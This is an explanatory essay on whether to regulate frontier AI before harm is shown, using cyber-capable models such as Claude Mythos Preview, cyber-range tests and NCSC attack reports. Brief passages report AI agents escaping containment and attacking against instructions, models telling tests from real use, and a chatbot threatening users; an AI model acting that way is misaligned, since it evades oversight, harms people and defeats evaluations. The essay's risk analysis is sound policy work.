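# Regulating emerging technologies before harm is demonstrated

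## The choice between acting early and waiting for harm

A government can adopt binding rules for a technology before anyone has observed the harm those rules should prevent, which lawyers call *ex ante* regulation, or it can wait until the harm has occurred. Under drug licensing, for example, a company generally may not sell a new medicine until it has persuaded an agency that the medicine is safe enough. By contrast, governments limited car exhaust only after millions of polluting cars were on the road. Lawyers, economists and philosophers of technology have argued for decades about when early regulation is justified, and the most capable AI systems are now the main case in dispute.

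A regulator may learn that a company has built an AI model that can find serious flaws in widely used software. An attacker could use such flaws to steal records or shut down a hospital's computers, but nobody has reported an attack that used the model. The regulator could order the company to withhold the model or sell it only to vetted customers, or it could do nothing until an attack happens. Even if the fear is well founded, withholding the model would hinder the people who defend that software, because they could use it to find and repair the flaws first. A real case of this kind arose in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the American company Anthropic. Britain's AI Security Institute judged it a step up from earlier models in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (2026).

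An AI model of this sort is a computer program produced by training rather than written line by line. Its developer, the company that trains it, runs enormous amounts of text and other data through a network of numerical settings, and an automatic procedure adjusts the settings until the network predicts the data well. Further training fits the model for work such as writing code. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so the term applies to different models as newer ones are developed. Training one from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science with contributions from more than 100 experts and advice from over 30 countries and international organisations.

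Developers cannot always predict what a model will be able to do, so they test it. In a capability test, testers give the model a task whose result they can check, and count how often it succeeds. For hacking, a common format is the capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model has to get past a system's defences and retrieve hidden information. Scores depend heavily on which exercise the testers pick. Bengio and colleagues cite one AI system that placed in the top 3% of a 2025 contest for high-school students and then failed every problem in a contest for professionals.

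### Capability, predicted harm and demonstrated harm

A capability is what a system can do under some conditions, whether or not anyone has used it to cause harm. A predicted harm is an injury or loss that someone infers from capabilities, trends, models or analogies before it occurs. A demonstrated harm is one that has occurred and can be traced to the technology.

Suppose a new drug, tested in a laboratory dish, blocks a channel that heart cells use to reset themselves between beats. Blocking the channel is a capability of the drug. A pharmacologist infers from it that some patients will suffer a dangerous disturbance of heart rhythm, which is a predicted harm. The inference depends on facts that the dish test cannot provide, such as how much of the drug reaches the heart at a normal dose. The harm is demonstrated when patients who took the drug collapse and their doctors can rule out the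 other likely causes.

AI systems that find software flaws are one example. In the final of the AI Cyber Challenge, organised by the US defence research agency DARPA, one AI system working on its own found 77% of the flaws that the organisers had planted in real software, and some that nobody had planted. One might predict that criminals will use similar systems to break into more computers, but the prediction holds only if they can obtain such a system and turn the flaws into working attacks before defenders repair them. As evidence of demonstrated harm, Bengio and colleagues report that in November 2025 an AI developer disclosed that an attacker had used its models for 80 to 90% of the effort in an intrusion. This disclosure links a particular break-in to a particular company's models. A rise in the total number of attacks would be much weaker evidence, since it could come from AI assistance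 or merely from better detection.

The hard part of meeting the definition is tracing the harm to the technology. A technology can do damage for a long time while nobody can show that it did, so a regulator who waits for demonstrated harm must wait for evidence of the cause as well as for the damage.

### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a technology policy researcher, gave the standard account of this dilemma in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. He set out two conditions for avoiding a technology's bad effects: someone must know that it has or will have them, and it must still be possible to change the technology to avoid them. The two conditions seldom hold at the same time. Early on, people can change the technology easily but know too little about its effects to justify doing so. Later they know enough, but "by the time these consequences are apparent, control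 has become costly and slow" (Collingridge, quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

*Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) sets out Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 a government could easily have changed the design and use of cars, but it could not have foreseen smog or the effects of lead in petrol. Today the damage is well known, but change is slow and expensive. This is partly because of what Collingridge called entrenchment, in which other technologies grow up around the first one, so that changing it means changing them too. Change also meets political resistance from people and firms that have acquired a stake in the technology as it is.

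Collingridge advised people to prefer decisions that are easy to correct, since he did not think better forecasting would solve the problem. He called a decision corrigible if people could discover a mistake quickly and undo it at little expense. In practice, this favours many small installations over a few huge ones, and options with low fixed costs, even at the loss of some economies of scale.

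Croy objects that the advice depends on knowledge that Collingridge said nobody has. Corrigibility costs money, and somebody has to decide how much to spend on it. If nobody in 1908 could foresee air pollution, then nobody could work out what it would cost to monitor the air, or whether the monitoring would pay for itself. The objection seems right, and it points to a milder version of the dilemma, since people are rarely completely ignorant of what a new technology will do. To take Croy's example, a person forecasting the effects of the electric car in 1990 had far more to go on than a person forecasting the effects of the car in 1908. Predictions vary in reliability, and a regulator can ask how reliable a given one is.

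The record since 1980 also favours the milder version. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, reviews about forty years of environmental and safety regulation and finds that the tension between knowledge and control is real but much less disabling than Collingridge's starkest wording implies. Regulators did well when a new technology caused harm in a familiar way, as when a novel factory process releases emissions whose chemistry is already understood. They also did well with civil aviation and, more controversially, nuclear power, where a small number of competent organisations built precaution into equipment and training. They had more trouble with newly discovered causes of harm, with risks that depend on how people respond to an invention, and with "diffuse, expansive, and weakly defined technological capabilities".

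That last phrase could also describe general-purpose AI. The model that finds software flaws is a mixed case. Breaking into computers through such flaws is an old and well-understood way of doing harm, but the model changes how quickly and cheaply someone can do it. A regulator therefore knows more about this danger than about how years of talking to chatbots will affect people's judgement.

The record is only partly reassuring. Rules usually arrived late, and *Social Control of Technological Risks* counts the result as a success only if nothing collapses suddenly or irreversibly while the rules catch up. The article also recounts an argument by Ludwig, Hilborn and Walters that when nobody is sure how much fishing a stock can bear, political pressure pushes the accepted estimate towards the optimistic end, and boats take too many fish. If that happens with other technologies, a regulator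 who waits will read the evidence too optimistically in the meantime.

### The evidence dilemma

For AI, Bengio and colleagues restate the problem as the evidence dilemma. A policymaker can act on limited evidence and risk bad rules, or wait for firm evidence and risk acting too late. Collingridge's dilemma is similar, but its emphasis is different. His late regulator knows what to do but finds it hard to do, whereas in the AI version the main problem with waiting is that people remain exposed to the danger while the evidence comes in. The early regulator's position also differs slightly. Rules can become hard to change, as technologies can, and Bengio and colleagues worry that a government acting too soon will entrench measures that do not work.

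Some current rules are already becoming outdated. They use the amount of computing power that went into training a model to determine whether it needs extra care. Developers have since learned to improve a model by letting it compute for longer each time it answers, and a threshold on training does not count that extra computation.

Collingridge's worry about control also applies to AI, sometimes more strongly. A small number of models underlie products in healthcare, finance and education, and changing a model after release disrupts the products that depend on it. Some developers also publish their models' numerical settings for anyone to download. Nobody can recall a model after that, so control can disappear within hours, whereas with the car it declined over decades.

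On this account, AI is especially hard to regulate because its capabilities grow fast and evidence about their effects arrives slowly. During 2025, AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, went from reliably finishing some programming jobs that take a person under ten minutes to finishing some that take about half an hour. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which drew on two years of research on more than 30 frontier systems, found them competitive with human experts, or better, in a growing number of fields. The best systems improve from month to month, while a major law typically takes years to draft, negotiate and put into effect.

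Evidence about AI's effects is slow to arrive partly because some effects take years to study, such as how chatbots affect their users over five years. Tests before release also do not reliably predict how models behave afterwards. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers trained language models to sound warm, and the models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. Their scores on standard tests hardly differed from those of more reliable models. It has become more common for models to distinguish a test from real use, which makes reassuring results harder to trust. Developers do not share much of what they learn about their own models outside the company.

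The survey's own history shows how quickly such evidence can go out of date. It needed an interim update between its first two annual editions. When the second came out in February 2026, its chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, told the news site Transformer in an interview, *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), that several concerns had been "only theoretical until this year". That edition covered evidence up to December 2025, when nobody had yet reported an AI system carrying out a real cyberattack from start to finish on its own. On 23 September 2026, less than ten months after that cut-off, Bengio told the UN Security Council that in recent months AI agents from leading companies had escaped containment and launched coordinated cyberattacks autonomously, against instructions (*Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*).

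One response is to write rules designed to produce evidence. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) quotes the first edition's statement of the dilemma and uses it to argue for public disclosure by developers, access for outside researchers and the reporting of adverse events. Such rules are less wasteful if the feared harm turns out to be imaginary, and they should improve later decisions. However, they do not help the regulator decide what to do about the flaw-finding model this month.

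### Two ways to be wrong

The regulator can err in either direction. A false alarm is regulation against a harm that would not have occurred. For example, if the regulator blocks the model when no attacker would ever have used it, software makers lose a good tool and no attack is prevented. The opposite error is a missed harm, where the regulator fails to act against a harm that does occur, such as when it allows the model and attackers use it on hospitals, harming patients.

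A missed harm is easier to recognize afterwards than a false alarm because it leaves victims, even if tracing their injuries to the technology takes time. When a regulator restricts a model and no attack follows, the restriction may have worked or there may never have been any danger, and the two cases look the same from the outside. Both supporters and critics of early regulation should therefore be wary of judging it by the absence of disasters.

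Given the same evidence, a regulator who acts more readily will miss fewer harms but raise more false alarms. Better evidence can reduce both errors. Until it arrives, the law decides which side gets the benefit of the doubt through the burden of proof, the standard of proof and the default. The burden of proof is the duty to produce evidence and persuade the decision-maker, and the side that bears it loses if it fails. The standard of proof is how strong the evidence must be to meet that burden. The default is what happens while the question remains open, such as whether the company may sell its product.

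Legal systems combine these in various ways, and when evidence is thin, the combination can decide the case. Suppose nobody can show whether the flaw-finding model will lead to attacks. The company can sell the model if the regulator has to prove danger, but not if the company has to prove safety. Several developers resolved a similar doubt in favor of caution in 2025, when they released new models with extra safeguards because, after testing, they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons.

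A regulator deciding about the flaw-finding model must therefore answer three questions. What evidence is there that the model will cause harm, and how much weight should that evidence carry before any harm has occurred? Who holds the evidence, and can anyone else check it? Who must prove what, and to what standard, before the company may sell the model or the regulator may block the sale?

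## What can count as evidence of a harm that has not happened

Even if the regulator has reliable and alarming test results for the flaw-finding model, it does not know whether anyone will get hurt. Whether a hospital loses the use of its computers depends on who gets the model, what they want, how competent they are and how well the hospital defends itself, and a test of the model provides poor evidence about most of these factors.

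### From capability to harm

An attacker first needs access to the model, or to another one as good. The attacker also needs the intent to do damage, which most people who can use a hacking tool never have. Next, the attacker needs the skill to pick a target, direct the model and turn a break-in into money or disruption, although a better model leaves less of this work to the person. Finally, the target's defences have to fail. Even then, the regulator should ask whether the attack would have happened without the model. The answer determines the marginal risk, which is the risk a technology adds beyond what existing tools make possible.

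In this invented example, the model's test score stays the same while the risk changes with the later steps. Suppose 1,000 criminal groups want to break into a hospital and 50 of them have the skill. Each skilled group tries once a year and hospitals stop 90% of attempts, so there are 5 break-ins a year. A company then releases a model that gives another 200 groups the skill. The 250 skilled groups now manage 25 break-ins a year, so the marginal risk is 20 a year. If only one in five of those 200 groups could get the model, there would be 90 skilled groups and 9 break-ins, a marginal risk of 4. If all 200 could get it, but hospitals used the same model to repair their software and stopped 98% of attempts, the 250 skilled groups would manage 5 break-ins, as many as before the release.

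Marginal risk also depends on the baseline. A regulator could compare a new model with a search engine or with the best model already on sale. The second comparison seems fairer to the company, but if each model adds only a little risk to the one before, no single release will look dangerous, even though the total increase after five releases may be large.

### Capability tests and Claude Mythos Preview

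Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and published test results the same day. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) described how their team at Anthropic looked for vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker could use) and exploits (working methods of using them). They put the model on an isolated machine with a program's source code and asked it to find a vulnerability. The model read the code, identified possible flaws, ran the program to check them and wrote a report. Another copy of the model then filtered out reports of trivial bugs.

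Within weeks the team had found thousands of vulnerabilities that it considered serious, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, for 27 years and would have let an attacker crash a machine remotely. The search that found it took a thousand runs and cost under $20,000. Mythos Preview was also far better at building exploits than its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, which had turned vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so 181 times when the team repeated the experiment.

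These are strong tests of capability, because a model cannot have memorised a flaw that nobody knew about. Anthropic hired contractors to check 198 of the reports, and they agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of cases. But more than 99% of the vulnerabilities still had no fix, so Anthropic could not safely publish the details, and outsiders could not verify most of the claim. For some vulnerabilities it published a cryptographic hash, a kind of fingerprint that lets readers confirm later that the company had the details in April. Finding a flaw also does not mean the model can exploit it. In one program of a kind that cloud companies use to keep customers' systems separate, the model found a serious memory error but failed to build a working exploit.

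In the AI Security Institute's own tests, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. That settles most doubts about whether the capability was real. It is harder to determine how much the model improved on earlier ones, and some sceptics thought Anthropic was exaggerating. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, reviewed the public evidence. It combined about fifteen tests, mostly of exploit-building, and estimated that the model was about seven months ahead of the existing trend, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months.

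Epoch AI was less sure how much better Mythos Preview was at finding vulnerabilities. Reports of serious vulnerabilities from 21 organisations ran 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. This rise may not mean that the model was much better, because the organisations were also spending far more on the search, and earlier models might have found the same flaws for the same money. The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked piece of software that had already gone through several AI scanners, received one minor vulnerability and four false reports from Mythos Preview. The model's marginal risk therefore lay mainly in its ability to develop exploits. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) gives this ability as a primary reason for the restricted release, since the model could build the parts of an attack and combine them into a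 complete one.

In *Project Glasswing* (2026), its announcement of that release, Anthropic predicted that such capabilities would soon spread, possibly to people with no commitment to using them safely, and that attacks could become much more frequent and destructive. It gave the model to eleven partner organisations, including Microsoft, Apple and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 others that maintain critical software, with up to $100 million in usage credits. It did not plan a general release. Before offering models of this class widely, it wanted safeguards that could detect and block their most dangerous outputs. The company was thus limiting attackers' access while giving defenders time to make repairs.

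### Trials with novices

A controlled trial can measure how much skill a model supplies. Researchers recruit untrained people, randomly assign them to work with the model or with only ordinary internet access, and give everyone the same task. The difference in success between the groups estimates the model's contribution, so this kind of trial is the most direct measure of marginal risk at the skill step.

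The result is still an estimate about volunteers, who may give up sooner than a criminal with months to spare and the prospect of a ransom, and researchers must choose a task that stops short of the real crime. Small trials are also poor at detecting changes in rare successes. Suppose a model raises a novice's chance of success from 0.5% to 2%. That would be serious across thousands of would-be attackers, but a trial with 100 people in each group would probably produce no success or one without the model and about two with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

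Carlini and colleagues report that engineers at Anthropic with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview one evening to find a way of taking over a computer remotely, and had a complete working exploit by the next morning. This anecdote is suggestive, but an engineer at an AI company is very different from a typical novice, and without a comparison group or a count of failures, nobody can use it to estimate how much the model helps novices.

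### Simulated attacks

A cyber range is a simulated network on which testers let a model attempt a whole attack. In April the AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview on a range called The Last Ones, a corporate network that takes 32 steps to take over, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of its 10 attempts and was the first model to do so. The range had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so the institute concluded only that it could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them.

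On 1 December the institute published results from a harder range, Zero Energy, which had automated protection on its machines and no deliberately planted way in. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, took it over in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed each time. The newer Astra model's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The testers had switched off the models' safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than the institute had intended. The institute did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

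Given these caveats, a real attack on a bank with a good security team would probably be harder than the simulated one. But the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, as Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber defence agency, pointed out. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports his comments. Haigh also warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation.

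A failed simulation also needs careful interpretation. In the April tests, Mythos Preview could not complete Cooling Tower, a range that simulates industrial control systems, because it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network. The test therefore did not properly measure its ability to attack the industrial part, and the failure was poor evidence that power stations were safe from the model. Epoch AI noted that a stronger version of the model later completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts.

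### Incidents and near misses

An incident is evidence that access, intent, skill and weak defences have come together at least once, which no laboratory test can establish. One example is the 2025 intrusion in which an attacker had AI do most of the work. But one case is a poor basis for estimating how often it will happen again.

A near miss is an event in which harm was stopped late. In autumn 2026, researchers using AI discovered two critical flaws in a programming language used by 70% of the world's websites, and governments and companies hurried to release security updates. In theory, an attacker could have used the flaws to control a web server without a password, according to *UK cyber chief says the UK will face AI cyberattacks*, an Associated Press report carried by Boston 25 News. Readers could reasonably conclude either that the defences worked or that a criminal may find the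 next such flaw first, and the episode alone is not enough to show which conclusion is right.

A clean record is also easy to overrate. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine times without disaster before it broke up in 1986. Those successes had helped make engineers complacent about safety warnings. Yet they were very weak evidence of safety, because even if one launch in ten ended in disaster, a shuttle would get through nine in a row about 39% of the time. A technology whose worst failures are rare can go for years without one and still be too dangerous to use.

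### Trends, forecasts and analogies

Tests and incidents involve existing models, but a law written today will also apply to future ones. One way to estimate what those models will be able to do is to extend a trend. The AI Security Institute tracks the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete, measured by how long a human expert would take. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reported that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then went well beyond even the faster trend.

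Over two years, revising the doubling time from eight months to 4.7 months raises the projected growth in task length from a factor of 8 to a factor of about 34. A regulator who had planned on the eight-month figure would have badly underestimated the models within months. The trend also covers only capability, so even a perfect extrapolation would not show who will use the models or what defences they will face.

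Expert forecasts can in principle cover every step leading to a harm, since a forecaster can weigh criminals' motives and hospitals' budgets along with the technology. But good forecasters have sometimes greatly underestimated how fast AI's capabilities would improve. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2023) describes the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which participants estimated when an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. The median answer was 2030 among the experts and 2035 among superforecasters, who are people with an outstanding record in forecasting contests. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached a gold-medal score in July 2025.

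A forecasting error of that size is a reason to be wary of confident claims that a capability is many years away. It is much weaker evidence about harm, because solving olympiad problems is not itself harmful, and a forecaster could easily underestimate what models can do while overestimating what criminals will do with them.

The remaining method is historical analogy, which Carlini and colleagues used to predict how the contest between attackers and defenders would end. Fuzzers are tools that feed a program huge numbers of random inputs until it crashes. When security researchers first deployed them on a large scale, people worried that attackers would use them to find flaws faster. Attackers did, but fuzzers are now a standard part of defence, and the team expects the same of AI models after a difficult transition. The comparison is fair for finding flaws. It is less helpful for exploits,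 because a fuzzer only makes a program crash and a person still has to build the attack. The comparison also doesn't show how long the transition will last or how much harm it will cause. An analogy is most useful for suggesting what to look for. Casper and colleagues recall that early work on the ozone layer predicted damage before anyone had detected it, and that the prediction prompted people to check.

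### How the prediction compares with the attacks of autumn 2026

On 24 November 2026, seven and a half months after Anthropic's announcement, the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers were using agentic frameworks, which are programs that let AI agents probe a network on their own. Security testers had developed these frameworks to check their clients' defences. One of them, Artex, was reportedly used in an attack that compromised the European Commission in October. The attackers combined the frameworks with cheap open models or access bought from illegal resellers, according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*.

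Anthropic had been right that attacks would become more frequent, but its main warning was about flaws that only highly skilled people used to find. The NCSC said that none of the weaknesses in these attacks was "new or novel". The attackers got in through default or leaked passwords, badly configured systems and weak points in the interfaces through which programs exchange data, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*. The agency specifically ruled out new memory-corruption bugs, the type Anthropic had demonstrated in April, according to UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks*. The NCSC thought that good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen.

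The feared kind of attack may be missing from the NCSC's account for several reasons. Anthropic's restrictions may have kept the capability from criminals, or its partners may have fixed the most useful flaws in time. Criminals may not have needed sophisticated exploits while so many systems still had default passwords. Such attacks may also have happened unnoticed. The frameworks make so much network noise that defenders can easily detect them, so an official count is more likely to include clumsy attacks than quiet ones. The November figures are not enough to distinguish between these explanations, or to confirm or refute the prediction about Mythos Preview.

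Marginal risk can rise without any new method of attack, so the label "not novel" should not reassure anyone very much. The NCSC said that the tools gave a typical attacker no new capability, but also that they worked faster than people, searched exhaustively, learned from failure immediately and cost little to run. In the invented example above, 50 skilled groups each made one attempt a year and achieved 5 break-ins. If a cheap tool lets each group make ten attempts using the same methods, the same defences will let through 50 break-ins.

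The NCSC's own earlier forecast was more accurate. In 2025 the NCSC predicted that by 2027 AI would almost certainly help attackers exploit known vulnerabilities and so increase the volume of attacks on systems without the latest fixes. It expected the most significant change to come from the use of AI to find and exploit flaws in code or configuration. The volume of attacks did rise, and configuration errors contributed, but stolen passwords and carelessness played a larger part than the NCSC expected. The forecast probably did well partly because the NCSC was cautious and mostly predicted more of what was already happening.

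The step at which a harm occurs matters to a regulator as much as the harm itself. An order to withhold Mythos Preview would have done little to stop people who were running open models against hospitals' default passwords. Requiring hospitals to change those passwords would have protected them far better, and would have been worthwhile even if AI had never improved.

### The dispute over evidence-based AI policy

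Researchers disagree about how much of this evidence a government should demand before it acts. In 2024 seventeen of them, led by the Stanford computer scientist Rishi Bommasani, called for AI policy based on science and argued that governments should require a high standard of evidence of the risks before adopting "highly committal" policy. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, made a similar argument when he vetoed an AI safety bill that year. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, wanted governments to keep to existing rules until they understood the risks AI adds to those of existing computer systems.

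Casper and colleagues wrote their paper in reply. They accept the use of evidence but argue that the available evidence is biased, so a government that waits for it will keep neglecting the same harms. They describe six biases, beginning with selective disclosure. After Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some of its users in 2023, for instance, the company never published a report explaining why. Researchers also prefer effects they can measure, and can more easily check a model for openly prejudiced statements than for subtle associations. Dangers without precedent leave no record until they occur. AI researchers come mostly from a few countries and social groups, and may overlook harms related to caste or religion in India. They also tend to prize performance. A study of 100 influential machine-learning papers found that it greatly outweighed user rights and ethical principles among the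 values the papers expressed. Finally, technology companies fund or employ many researchers, and five of the 2024 article's seventeen signatories had company ties that it did not disclose.

Most of these biases are plausible, but they do not all hide danger. A company may also gain from advertising how powerful its model is, as the sceptics suspected Anthropic of doing. Undisclosed company ties are a reason to check an argument carefully, but they do not refute it. Casper and colleagues argue more convincingly about what a government should do when evidence is missing, because their answer does not depend on the direction of the bias.

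"Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy" distinguishes substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how they go about it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive regulation, and a requirement to print nutrition facts is process regulation. The paper argues that ignorance can justify postponing a ban but is a reason to adopt the labelling rule now, because the rule produces the missing information. It proposes 15 objectives for process regulation and compares how far seven jurisdictions had met them in February 2025. The comparison includes measures that were still only proposals, which are marked with an asterisk.

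| Objective | Brazil | Canada | China | EU | South Korea | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government AI institute | Partly* | Yes | Partly* | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Registration of frontier models | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Partly* |
| Documents on intended use and basic facts | Partly* | No | Partly | Yes | Partly | No | No |
| Internal risk assessment | Yes* | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | No |
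| Independent risk assessment | No | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | No |
| Plans to reduce risks to society | Partly* | No | Partly | Yes | Partly | No | No |
| Monitoring after release | No | No | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Documents on security measures | No | No | Partly | Yes | No | No | No |
| Documents on computing power used | No | No | No | Partly | No | No | Partly* |
| Documents on shutdown procedures | Yes* | No | No | Partly | No | No | No |
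| Access to documents for public and authorities | No | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | No |
| Comparison of developers' documents in court | No | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Labels on AI-generated content | No | No | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | No |
| Protection for whistleblowers | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Incident reporting | Yes* | No | No | Yes | No | No | No |

The EU had fully met nine of the objectives and partly met five. Britain and Canada had each met one, by setting up an institute. No jurisdiction let courts compare a developer's documents with those of its peers, although this is the part of the scheme that would make the documentation requirement effective. Lawyers commonly advise companies not to write down the dangers they notice, because an opponent could use the record against them in court. If the law requires that record, and a court can compare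 it with what more careful competitors wrote, the company has a reason to look for dangers and deal with them.

Casper and colleagues consider the burden of such rules small. That seems right for registration, where the worst outcome is that some companies file unnecessary forms. The burden is less obviously small for independent risk assessment, because outsiders need time, expertise and access to valuable secrets. They reply that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already promised to do the most burdensome things on the list. That answers the objection for the largest developers, though a smaller one might find the same duties heavy. They answer the worry that process rules will lead to bans by arguing that any ban would come from people acting on what they had learned, which is how evidence-based policy should work.

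By July 2025 Bommasani and a group that included several of the 2024 signatories had set out a fuller programme, much of it close to what Casper and colleagues wanted. They recommended incentives for testing models before release, compulsory disclosure of safety practices to governments and the public, the reporting of harms after release, and legal protection for outside researchers who probe models in good faith. They also acknowledged that industries, including tobacco, had used calls for more evidence to justify inaction. The California Report on Frontier AI Policy, which Bommasani helped to write and which was published in June 2025, treats modelling, simulation, adversarial testing and historical comparison as evidence, along with observed harm. It notes, for example, that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do great damage.

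The two sides therefore agree that governments should not wait for demonstrated harm before they make companies produce and share information. But Casper and colleagues would require outside assessments, while Bommasani's group would encourage them. Casper and colleagues also defend using a model's training computation or cost to decide which developers must register. Bommasani's group does not want governments to rely on such measures alone, and it puts more weight on marginal risk. It also favours stronger defences elsewhere in society, such as controls on the suppliers of biological materials, which would also reduce the danger from people who never use AI.

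Neither programme would have settled whether a government should block the sale of Mythos Preview in April 2026. Blocking it would have been a substantive rule. Casper and colleagues accept that limited understanding can be a reason to wait before making such rules, and Bommasani's group gives no figure for its high standard of evidence. The group does suggest that governments agree in advance on what they will do if particular evidence appears, so that people who disagree about when it will appear can still agree on the response. A government might have announced in April that it would restrict any model able to take over a well-defended network without human help. After the Zero Energy result in December, people would have argued about whether a network with no security team counts as well defended. The government could settle that by wording the condition more carefully, but it would still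 have to decide how likely and how severe an attack must be to justify the restriction.

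## How likely a harm must be before regulation is justified

A 10% chance of a serious attack might justify one rule and not another, because rules differ in the burden they impose and in how much damage they would prevent. The simplest way to account for this is to compare the expected losses with a rule, including its burden, to the expected losses without it.

Let p be the probability that the harm occurs if there is no rule, and L the loss if it does. Let e be the share of that loss the rule would prevent, and C the cost of the rule, which people pay whether or not the harm would have occurred. Without the rule the expected loss is pL. With it, the expected loss is p(1 − e)L, plus the cost C. The rule is worth having if the second total is smaller than the first, which simplifies to

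p × e × L > C

Dividing both sides by eL gives the threshold, the probability above which the regulator should act:

p* = C / (eL)

Suppose the regulator fears that attackers will use the flaw-finding model to do $200 billion of damage, and is considering a rule that would cost $3 billion. If the attack came, the rule would prevent 30% of the damage, or $60 billion. The rule's cost is 5% of that saving, so the regulator should adopt it if it thinks the attack is more than 5% likely. A false alarm would waste $3 billion, while missing a real harm would forgo a net saving of $57 billion, which is 19 times as much, so it is worth risking up to 19 false alarms to avoid one missed harm.

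The threshold changes a great deal with the cost of the rule and the share of the loss it prevents:

| Cost of the rule (C) | Share of the loss prevented (e) | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| $3 billion | 30% | 5% |
| $12 billion | 30% | 20% |
| $3 billion | 5% | 30% |
| $12 billion | 5% | 120% |

If a poorly aimed rule prevents 5% of the loss and a well-aimed rule prevents 30% at the same cost, an attack must be six times as likely to justify the poorly aimed one. The rule in the bottom row would cost more than it saved even if the attack were certain, so no evidence of danger could justify it.

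Stout (2026), in *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer*, makes a similar point about proposals to have licensed bodies verify whole AI systems. He thinks the danger usually comes from particular capabilities and who can access them, so he would consider identity checks, like those banks use, for customers who want the most sensitive capabilities. These checks could work well against criminals who buy access from a developer. They would do almost nothing about people who download an open model, or about an AI agent that acts against its developer's instructions, so a narrow rule can also be badly aimed.

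A rule that prevents little harm may still be justified if it costs little. If registering frontier models cost $10 million and prevented only 0.1% of the $200 billion loss, its threshold would also be 5%. Limits on how companies deploy their models can cost far more, and Casper and colleagues agree that such limits need careful cost-benefit analysis.

The formula assumes the regulator must act now or never, so it leaves out the value of what the regulator might learn by waiting. It also counts a dollar the same whoever loses it, which is questionable if developers pay for the rule and hospital patients suffer the harm.

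### How much evidence is enough

Philosophers of science have long argued that the evidence a person needs depends on how serious a mistake would be. Richard Rudner gave a well-known version of the argument in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). Evidence never proves a scientific hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. A scientist should want to be very sure that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of some poison, but can accept much weaker evidence that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Rudner also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project scientists had wanted to be that the first atomic bomb would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction.

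Douglas explains in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) that the philosopher Carl Hempel later used the term "inductive risk" for the chance of being wrong in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. The threshold formula is a special case in which the hypothesis is that the harm will occur, and accepting it means adopting the rule. Bommasani and his colleagues demand a high standard of evidence before "highly committal" policy, and the formula partly supports them because such policy usually has a large C. But the size of the loss and the aim of the rule matter just as much, so a rule with a large C can sometimes be justified on fairly weak evidence.

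The 5% threshold in the example is a probability of harm. It is unrelated to the 5% significance level that scientists often use, which limits how often a test will report an effect when there is none. If a trial with novices failed to reach significance, the regulator could still think that an attack was 10% likely, which would be enough to justify the $3 billion rule.

One objection to Rudner is that scientists can report a probability and let officials decide whether it is high enough. Rudner replied that a scientist who reports a probability has already accepted the hypothesis that this number is right. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees with critics that his argument is flawed but defends its conclusion for scientists who advise governments.

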